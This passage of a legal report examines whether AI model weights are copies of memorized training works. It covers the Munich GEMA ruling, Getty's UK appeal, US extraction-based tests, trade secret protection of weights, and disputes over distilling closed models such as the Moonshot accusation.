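The comparisons are less helpful for deciding how easily a work must be retrievable, because an MP3 player produces the same recording every time. This hardly mattered in the Munich case, because ChatGPT produced the lyrics on request. But if a passage appears only once in a thousand tries, a later court could accept the whole Munich judgment and still rule either way.

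### The text and data mining exception

An exception in EU copyright law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends, unless the rightsholder has reserved this use. OpenAI relied on this exception. The court distinguished three stages: assembling the training data, training the model and using it. It accepted that the exception can cover copies made in assembling the data, but did not apply it to the copies that training leaves in the model, because those copies do more than prepare for an analysis.

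The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the exception is based on the assumption that mining extracts only information and so does not threaten an author's income. A copy in the model does threaten that income, and authors receive no payment under the exception. Extending it would therefore leave authors bearing the whole risk of memorization, although only OpenAI had created that risk.

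GEMA had reserved its rights on its website, but under this reasoning a memorized lyric would fall outside the exception even without a reservation. The judges found the point so clear that they did not refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### What OpenAI has to do

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its language models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It separately prohibited OpenAI from giving users the lyrics through ChatGPT. OpenAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned, and pay damages on that basis. GEMA lost one claim, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as alleging that ChatGPT violated the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

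OpenAI could obey the order about ChatGPT's answers by filtering them, but a filter would not satisfy the order about the models, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. To comply with that order, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics, stop using the models in Germany or get GEMA's permission. It had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025.

The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce each of the two bans during the appeal if it provides €200,000 as security.

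### How much of the conflict is about law

The courts applied different rules. The London court considered whether Stability had dealt in an imported infringing copy, while in Munich GEMA accused OpenAI itself of making copies. The two countries still define copying similarly. British law includes storage in any medium by electronic means, and German law includes reproduction by any process.

The courts probably disagreed more because of the evidence than because one case involved an image model and the other a language model. Both kinds of model can memorize individual works. GEMA showed ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics of all nine songs, and OpenAI accepted that it had trained on them, whereas Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures.

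Most of the conflict between the two rulings is about facts. If GEMA had conceded that GPT-4 did not store the lyrics, the Munich court would have had no basis for finding a copy in the model. If Getty had typed a short caption and received one of its own photographs, the High Court would have had to decide whether the weights stored the photograph. Getty would have had a good chance of winning that point, given how broadly the judge read "any medium".

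The courts disagree partly about law. The High Court judge contrasted learned patterns with stored works, whereas the Munich judges held that a work can be stored as patterns. A British court that took her contrast literally might rule against a photographer even if a model reproduced his picture almost exactly. But her case didn't involve a memorized picture, so the contrast is weak guidance for cases that do.

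Getty's argument about section 27(3), that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, is also purely legal. It had no equivalent in Munich because GEMA did not need one.

### The appeals and two later cases

The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Law360's *Getty granted permission to appeal* (2025) reports that she called the question novel and significant, with possibly far-reaching consequences for AI models and software in general. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending, and it appears to be undecided as of December 2026. Because of Getty's concession, the Court of Appeal may never have to decide whether a memorized picture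 is a copy.

OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court also appears to be undecided. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending.

GEMA won again in the same regional court on July 31, 2026, against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Rasputin", "Mambo No. 5" and, again, "Atemlos". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, says Suno may not reproduce the songs or train its model on them without permission, and must disclose its profits. Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted it had used some of them, including "Forever Young", during development.

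Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages, while laut.de says that the payments are not finally settled. Both may be right, since a German court can hold a company liable first and decide the amount later, as in the OpenAI case. The judgment is not final. It is also unclear how much the judgment adds on whether a model is a copy, because The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* presents memorization as GEMA's argument, not as a finding of the court.

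*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows this.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes it. Szpunar wants the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He also says that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers, and that the text and data mining exception generally permits training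 on protected works.

Most of his advice concerns articles that the chatbot fetches from the web when a user asks about the news. Google may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the article. Anyone may use the facts in an article. None of this depends on the weights, because the chatbot finds the article after training.

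Szpunar's view of training could help OpenAI on appeal, but not necessarily with the memorized lyrics. The Munich court objected to copies that remain in the finished model, and a rule that permits copying during training may not cover them. GEMA could also rely on its reservation of rights. Szpunar (2026), his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, puts the trained model under its own heading among the matters he considers hypothetical, and he gives only a provisional view on some of these. His opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment. If the judges agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may leave the status of weights to a later case.

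### Importing weights and serving a model from abroad

A developer that trains a model in the United States can send British customers the weights or sell them API access. Sending the weights imports an article into the UK, which is lawful under the High Court's ruling as long as the weights store no protected work. If Getty wins its appeal, importing such weights could still be an infringement, provided that the same training would have infringed copyright in the UK and the importer had reason to know it. If the weights stay in America, nothing is imported, and Getty's argument fails whatever the Court of Appeal decides. A British photographer could then sue only over the pictures that the model sends to users.

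Location matters in Germany too. The Munich court applied German law because GEMA wanted protection in Germany, and OpenAI ran ChatGPT partly from a server there. Hogan Lovells describes the ban as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, although the order does not mention servers. If OpenAI moved the weights to Ireland, GEMA might have to sue over them under Irish law, which must follow the same EU directive. In the United States, whether weights are a copy is still unsettled. The separate ban on ChatGPT's answers would still protect the songwriters wherever the server was.

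Copyright therefore puts more pressure on developers that publish weights than on those that sell access. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done the opposite, because its controls did not apply to published weights.

### A copyright injunction against a dangerous model

Suppose a hosted model can write working cyberattacks and also recites "Atemlos". GEMA could ask a German court for an injunction against the copy of the song in the weights. Since nobody can simply cut the song out of the file, the developer might have to take the whole model off its German servers.

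It would last only until the developer retrained the model without the lyrics or paid GEMA for a license, and the model would still write cyberattacks as well as before. GEMA would have no claim against the weights if the model had never memorized a protected work, and it would have the same claim against a harmless model that recited the song.

A security agency could not bring the case either, because the claim belongs to the rightsholders, who may prefer a payment to a ban. The process is also slow. GEMA sent OpenAI a formal warning in November 2024 and won its first judgment a year later.

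If Getty wins its appeal, rightsholders in the UK could act against far more models, because they would not have to prove memorization and many leading models were trained at least partly on unlicensed work. But a developer that had licensed all of its training data could still freely import a dangerous model. Szpunar wrote that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications, and cyberattacks are clearly among those it does not address.

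An import ban would also have little effect on open weights. The British Act exempts imports for private and domestic use, so a hobbyist could still download the model at home.

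## 2025 and 2026: the unsettled American question, and what follows if a model is a copy

Lemley and Cooper point out that no American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work in its training data, although they count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most of these lawsuits concern the copies that developers make before and during training. Whether the finished model is itself a copy is a separate question, and it matters because developers keep the model, sell access to it and sometimes publish it, and a court might order them to destroy it.

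### What the Copyright Act means by a copy

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work "in copies". Section 101 defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, by any technology, and from which someone can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate it, directly or with a machine. Under the same section, a work is fixed when its embodiment in a copy, "by or under the authority of the author", is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration".

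Lemley and Cooper noticed that these definitions, read literally, make an infringing copy impossible. Suppose a pirate prints a novel. Because the author did not authorize the printing, the novel is not fixed in the books, so the books are not copies and the pirate has not infringed the right to make copies. If the author had authorized the printing, the books would be copies, but the printing would not infringe.

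Courts have always ignored this problem, or perhaps never noticed it, and Lemley and Cooper do not expect it to protect any developer from liability. They use it to argue that judges cannot rely on the plain meaning of the Act and may have to consider its purpose. That argument may be too quick, because the rest of the definition works well enough without the phrase about authority. Weights last for years on a disk, so they meet the duration requirement. It is harder to decide whether a novel is embodied in them, and the Act does not define embodiment.

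### The Copyright Office and the derivative-work claims

In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. The report starts from cases in which a model produces a work from its training data that the prompt did not supply. For example, an image model given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a nearly identical version of a portrait it had trained on. The Office reasons that the picture must have come from the weights. Weights do not change without further training, so it considers them fixed, and software can display what they contain.

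The Office therefore sees "a strong argument" that copying such weights also copies the memorized work, even if the person copying them had no part in training. It limits this argument to models that retain substantial protected expression. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for treating everything in a fixed set of weights as a fixed copy. The Office's report does not bind courts.

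Authors and artists had already tried a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film. In 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called this claim by book authors "nonsensical", and another California judge dismissed a similar claim by artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. American courts generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to protected expression in the original, and a list of weights does not resemble a novel merely because the novel influenced it. In London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was infringing because of how it was made, and lost for much the same reason.

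The artists amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion still contained their works in mathematical form. In 2024, the judge in *Andersen* let the claim proceed against a company that had downloaded and used the model but had not helped train it. The judge was deciding only whether the artists had alleged enough to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the ruling consistent with the one in the Meta case, because the authors suing Meta had not alleged that its models could output their books.

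### Cases still waiting for a ruling

PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next important hearing in the artists' case is on September 29, 2027. At summary judgment, a judge decides claims without a trial if the essential facts are not in dispute.

Publishers suing OpenAI in New York over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on November 2, 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). This rate is useful evidence of what ordinary users receive, but it provides little evidence of what the weights contain, because most users never ask for an article and filters may block the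 output when they do.

The judge might not need to decide what the weights contain. The main dispute is over fair use, a defense that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. A use is transformative if it serves a new purpose, and *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that the court should judge this by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that training is not transformative and that publishers already have a market for licensing it. If the judge accepts Sag's view, OpenAI could win even if its models have memorized many articles.

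Music publishers have asked Judge Lee in California to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing. She too could rule on training and outputs without deciding whether Claude's weights are a copy of the lyrics.

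### A test based on ease of extraction

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley used to represent the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and a case against Anthropic, but the test would count against some developers. It divides works into three classes:

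- **Reliably extractable works.** Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first Harry Potter book almost exactly from a short prompt, and gives the same result each time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy.
- **Works extractable only by repeated chance.** Someone may have to run a prompt hundreds or thousands of times. Here they think there is probably no copy in the legal sense.
- **Works that nobody can extract.** Meta trained on *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued it. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences, it named the main character, whom the prompt had not mentioned, but did not reproduce the text. As far as current methods can show, the model does not contain a copy.

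The second class is the hardest to justify. Suppose a model outputs a memorized passage once in 1,000 tries. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the file, since a model that stored every text it could write would have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper suggest that the memorized passage was not stored there either, and that the model creates it at the moment of extraction.

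They acknowledge that each of the other outputs might have a probability of only one in 100 million. When the researchers tested models on books published after training, comparable passages had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage with a probability of 10⁻³ is at least ten trillion times as likely as those, which is very hard to explain unless the weights contain information about that passage.

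A better reason to exclude such works is that nobody could read them this way. A page of a novel has roughly 400 tokens, or eight passages of 50. If each passage has a probability of 0.001 after the correct text before it, the chance of getting the whole page in one attempt is

0.001⁸ = 10⁻²⁴

But this assumes random sampling. A deterministic decoding procedure can often return nearly the same text in one try, which would move the work into the first class. So a model's legal status could depend on which procedure an expert uses in court, and a new technique could turn a lawful model into an infringing copy without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as extraction research advances. They do not quantify "relatively little effort", so a developer could not easily know in advance which of its models pass.

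### Compressed files, gardens and games

Comparisons with older technologies help with parts of this problem. Like the Munich court, Lemley and Cooper consider the comparison with lossy compression, but they stress that a compressed file gives the same imperfect copy every time. The comparison therefore suits Llama 3.1 70B's reproduction of Harry Potter better than a passage that a model produces only by chance.

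Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet*, but nobody would call it a copy of *Hamlet*, because the user has to supply the play. This is probably the most useful of their comparisons. Word is as stable as any set of weights, so stability is not enough to make a file a copy, and how much the user has to type in also matters. When a few opening words produce an entire Harry Potter book, the user has supplied only a tiny fraction of it.

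In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a garden could not have copyright because it keeps changing and so is not fixed. A developer might compare the garden to a chatbot, whose answers also change. Lemley and Cooper think the ruling goes too far even for gardens, since people can plan and largely reproduce them. The ruling helps developers very little anyway, because a model's weights stay the same while its answers vary.

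Variation has not stopped courts from protecting video games either. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that files creating new levels for a game infringed as derivative works, even though they contained only instructions for using the game's pictures and not the pictures themselves. Weights that have memorized a novel are a stronger case for infringement in one respect, because the words come from the weights and not from another program. But the case is also weaker because a model can write almost anything, whereas a game's stored pictures and rules limit what a player can see.

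### Whether a later filter or repair helps

A developer that discovers its model has memorized a novel may filter the model's outputs or try to make the model unlearn the text. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither undoes the infringement, even if the model's outputs become statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the novel. They argue that the infringement was complete when the developer copied the book, much as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft.

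They also argue that the repaired weights remain a copy, because the Act allows for a machine to make a work perceptible and someone might still recover the novel through an extraction attack. This is convincing for filters, which leave the novel in the file, but it fits badly with their assumption of a perfect repair. If the repaired model behaves exactly like one never trained on the novel, no prompt will extract the novel more easily from one than from the other. A court would need other evidence that the novel was still in the weights, such as the model reproducing it after a little retraining.

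Deleting a copy does not cancel liability for having made it, so the argument about completed infringement can support a claim for damages. But it does not show that today's weights are a copy, and it depends on training being unlawful. Utsunomiya and colleagues think the fair use defense should fail, but the judges in *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use.

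They recommend saving the model often during training, much as in the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues, so that a developer can retrain from the last version that had not seen an unauthorized source. Retraining this way would give much better evidence of removal than unlearning does. It would take little compute only if the source came late in training, but a popular novel may appear in so many web pages that the last version without it dates from near the start.

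### Downloads, defenses and damages

If a model contains a copy of a protected work, making the model is infringement unless a defense applies, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the work. Lemley and Cooper note that courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy counts only when it communicates something to people. A partial copy also counts if it includes more than a trivial amount of protected expression. Many models have memorized the standard copyright notice from the front of books, but that would not be infringement.

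Publishing the weights makes the problem much bigger. A closed developer keeps its copies of the model in its own data centers, whereas each download of an open-weight model would create another copy of the memorized novel, and a company that downloads the model to its server would be making that copy itself. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly just because of how developers distribute them, but there is at least some reason, since users of an open model can extract the novel without a provider's filter blocking them.

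Damages would not necessarily rise in proportion to downloads. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, a rightsholder can choose statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer whose model contains one novel would not owe that amount again for every download, although the number of downloads could affect how much a court awards. The companies that downloaded the model could also face claims.

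One of a developer's two main defenses is that the copying was *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter. Courts sometimes excuse copying on this ground, for example when a picture appears briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending the defense to memorized works that users cannot practically extract from the model. That might protect a hosted model with good filters, but it would be a poor defense for weights that anyone can run without those filters.

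The other defense is fair use. If the novel stays in the weights and only influences how the model writes other things, many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to the stored copy. But the model, unlike most training data, is usually a commercial product, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol. The law on training could still change. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup but emphasized that the case did not involve generative AI.

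Licensing every memorized work in advance would be very difficult, because developers would first have to identify them. The researchers used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3.

### Proposals to change the definition

Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule about outputs. They would ideally have Congress delete "reproduced" from the Act's phrase "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", so that copyright covered only copies that reach people. They are reluctant to ask for this because lobbyists might make the law worse once Congress reopened it. The deletion also might not be enough, because the definition would still include objects from which someone can perceive a work with a machine, and anyone can read most of a Harry Potter book by prompting Llama 3.1 70B.

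Courts could instead extend rulings that the brief buffers used in streaming are not copies. In one case, each piece of a television program stayed in the buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. Weights last far longer, as Lemley and Cooper acknowledge, so the comparison depends on treating both as steps toward an output. They also concede that both this approach and the *de minimis* one would go beyond current law.

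An output rule would work reasonably well for hosted models, since a rightsholder can sue the provider when its service reproduces her book. It would protect her much less from open-weight models, which people run privately on computers she cannot monitor.

### Destroying a model that can write cyberattacks

A court can impound allegedly infringing copies during a case and order their destruction in its final judgment under section 503 of the Copyright Act. The section also covers printing plates, masters and other articles used to reproduce such copies. A rightsholder who proved that a model's outputs infringe could therefore argue for the model's destruction even if the court did not consider the weights a copy. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its works.

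Suppose a closed model contains a novel and can also write working cyberattacks. Like the FTC's deletion orders, a court order to destroy every copy of the weights would remove both without anyone having to find either in the file. But courts have discretion over whether to order destruction, and Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons not to. A judge might consider it excessive when damages would compensate the novelist. American courts also weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, so the danger of cyberattacks might favor destruction, but only after the novelist had proved infringement.

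As with the German injunction, the developer could then retrain without the work or pay for a license. If it settled with the novelist before judgment, the court would probably order nothing.

For a published model, a takedown notice would be faster than a lawsuit. Under section 512 of the Act, hosting sites can avoid liability for what their users upload if they meet certain conditions, including removing material promptly after a valid notice from the rightsholder. If weights can be infringing copies, a novelist could try sending a notice to a site that hosts them, but would have to find and sue separately anyone who had already downloaded the model. A government agency worried about cyberattacks could not send such a notice unless it represented the owner of a copyright that the model infringed.

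## Weights as trade secrets, and copying a model by querying it

A developer that finds a leaked copy of its weights on a hosting site might also want to send a copyright takedown notice. To do so, it must own a copyright in the weights, and it probably doesn't. A model can infringe a novelist's copyright even if the company that trained it has no copyright in the model.

Developers of closed models rely instead on trade secret law and on contracts with their customers. These protections work reasonably well against an employee who leaves with the weights, but they are much less certain against a competitor that trains its own model on the closed model's answers without obtaining the weights.

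### Nobody chose the numbers

American copyright law requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office won't register a picture that a program made from a prompt alone, because it regards the prompt as similar to instructions given to a commissioned artist. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that the same reasoning applies to weights. A developer selects the data and the training method, but the training process sets each number.

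Copyright also does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) considers this objection harder to overcome than the one about authorship, because each weight is an instruction that only that number can express.

A developer's best reply is that object code is also a long list of numbers that people can't read, and copying it infringes copyright. But a programmer wrote the source code behind it, and weights have no equivalent. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright is unlikely to protect weights in most cases. A developer could try claiming copyright in memorized passages of text it owns, but that claim would be hard to reconcile with telling judges that memorization is rare.

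The EU also gives database makers a separate right that rewards investment in collecting data, but it fits weights poorly. The Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse racing fixtures, that investment in creating the data doesn't count toward this right, and training creates the weights. A database also has to consist of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

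### Licenses without a copyright behind them

Copyright makes a license powerful because the owner can sue anyone who copies without permission, including people it has never dealt with. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the license for an open model is at most a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who accepts the terms on a developer's website may have made a contract, but a colleague who gets the file from her has not agreed to those terms.

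The contract terms may also be unenforceable. Federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims that protect much the same rights, and Henderson and Lemley think this could defeat terms that restrict the use of uncopyrightable material. They expect terms against building a competing product to be even harder to enforce than terms against misuse. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts for violations, but none had sought damages or an injunction.

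Developers keep adding license terms even though the terms may be unenforceable. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), licenses for open-weight models are increasingly customized and may demand much more than attribution. Large companies will probably obey even unenforceable terms to avoid lawsuits, but criminals will not. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave this to private terms that courts may not enforce.

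### The tests for a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue in federal court, and the Economic Espionage Act makes theft a crime. Under the definition that both use, information is a trade secret if:

- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret;
- it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

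The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". This suits weights well, because a particular arrangement of 70 billion weights may be worth a great deal even though a single weight of 0.013 is worth nothing by itself.

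Neither test requires an author, and a judge does not have to work out what the weights contain. Of the older categories that lawyers have applied to weights, trade secrecy probably fits best.

### On a server, leaked and published

Weights that stay on a provider's server should pass both tests easily. Millions of people may use the model, but they receive only its answers. The owner's precautions only have to be reasonable. A developer that follows the security rules in the European code will have good evidence that its precautions are reasonable, while one that lets every employee copy the weights to a laptop might not.

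Meta lost control of LLaMA, the first model in its Llama series, within about a week. In February 2023 it began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial license. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, relying on the copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt it has.

Trade secret law would have given Meta a claim against whoever leaked the file, if Meta could find that person. Meta might also have had a claim against people who downloaded the file knowing where it came from, because liability extends to those who know, or should know, that someone else obtained a secret improperly. Some of those downloaders could have argued that the weights were not secret because Meta had given them to too many applicants.

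Once information is widely known, newcomers can use it freely. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because hundreds of websites already had it. The court accepted that a secret could survive a posting that was obscure or brief. A developer that gets a leaked file taken down within hours may therefore still have a secret, but LLaMA spread much too widely for that.

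A developer that publishes its weights gives up their secrecy. It can still keep its training data and methods secret, and another company that fine-tunes the model privately can treat its own version as a trade secret.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-known prosecution over AI trade secrets concerned hardware and software, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while pursuing business with two Chinese technology companies. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

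Documents like these are much easier to steal than weights. As plain text, 2,000 pages fill about six megabytes, which would take ten minutes to copy at ten kilobytes per second. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take 162 days at that rate. The documents would help a competitor build the machines for training many models, but would not give it a finished model.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, which requires a connection to a foreign state, because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s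 espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Ding is appealing.

The government then sanctioned Ding's company in October 2026, along with a Chinese investment firm and three of that firm's funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreign entities that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had first used the act that February, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. Foley & Lardner notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people responsible are abroad.

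No court appears to have ruled yet on the theft of a leading model's weights. The owner could probably prove easily that the weights were secret and valuable. A thief could change many of them slightly by fine-tuning the model, but an expert with both files could probably still recognize it. If the thief offered only API access, the owner would first have to persuade a judge to order an inspection of the thief's copy.

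### How distillation works

Distillation does not require a stolen file. A developer sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If the student has access to the teacher's probabilities, it can minimize

L = −Σ q(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p(v) is the student's. The student learns that "cat" is the likeliest next word, and also how much less likely "chair" is. A commercial service may return only text, in which case the student learns from one chosen token at a time, as in ordinary training.

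The student has its own weights, none of which has to match the teacher's, and it may even have a different architecture. Henderson and Lemley also cite 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that an outsider can reconstruct simple models by querying them often enough. Nobody has reconstructed the full weights of a leading language model this way.

### Theft, reverse engineering or breach of contract

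Under the American definition, "improper means" of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is expressly lawful.

A developer arguing that distillation is improper should focus on how the competitor got the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported jointly that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The developer could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected millions of insurance quotes from a website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could still be improper means, even though anyone could look up a quote for free.

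The competitor's best argument is that the answers were never secret. The provider sells them, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign users whatever rights the companies have in the outputs, although Anthropic does so only if users comply with its terms. Compulife's database existed before the bot queried it, whereas a model generates most of its answers on request. The student model also doesn't acquire the teacher's weights, training data or source code. On this view, distillation resembles buying a competitor's product and using it to learn how to build one that performs similarly.

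Lying to open an account is improper, but it matters for a trade secret claim only if the account revealed a secret. American courts expect an owner to identify its secret fairly precisely, and "the ability to write good code" is probably too vague. A better candidate is the reasoning that some models write before answering, which developers often hide or summarize. In October 2026 Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to extract such reasoning from Claude (Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

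The EU Trade Secrets Directive permits people to study and test a publicly available product, but its recitals allow the parties to agree otherwise by contract, within limits set by other laws. A valid ban on distillation in the terms of service could therefore help a trade secret claim more in Europe than in the United States.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, since developers' terms commonly forbid using outputs to build competing models. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have reported distillation in violation of their terms. But the developer has to identify who was behind the accounts and enforce a judgment against them, possibly in China. A company that buys the outputs from someone else has not agreed to the terms. Judges may also have little sympathy for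 the developers, who trained their own models on other people's writing, generally without permission.

### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House accused it of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build the model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

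The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American goods and technology to listed companies. Commerce can add a company for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, without showing that it stole a trade secret. By contrast, the statute behind sanctions like those imposed on Ding's network requires significant theft of trade secrets.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal backing, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between the releases of the American and Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The ministry is right that the law is unsettled. Its timing argument is weaker, because a developer can add distilled answers late in training.

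As of early December, the government did not appear to have listed or sanctioned Moonshot over distillation. In July, an official had described talks about a listing as preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Zhou Zhou found in mid-October that no Chinese developer of open-weight models had yet been listed over distillation. In June, Malay Mail (2026) had carried a Reuters report that the administration was already holding back more than 100 listings, including one for DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China.

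Congress did not settle the legal question either. In October, a bipartisan bill proposed federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In their November 20 report, the House committees recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

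### How much distillation explains

The same report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Several people who follow the field closely doubt this. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". His opinion is more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. According to Uren, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

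The cost of queries supports part of their view. At $10 per million tokens, buying 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B, would cost $150 million, so a developer is unlikely to replace the main part of training with another company's answers. But a billion tokens would cost only $10,000, and a well-chosen billion could matter a lot in the later stages of training, when a model learns to solve problems and use tools.

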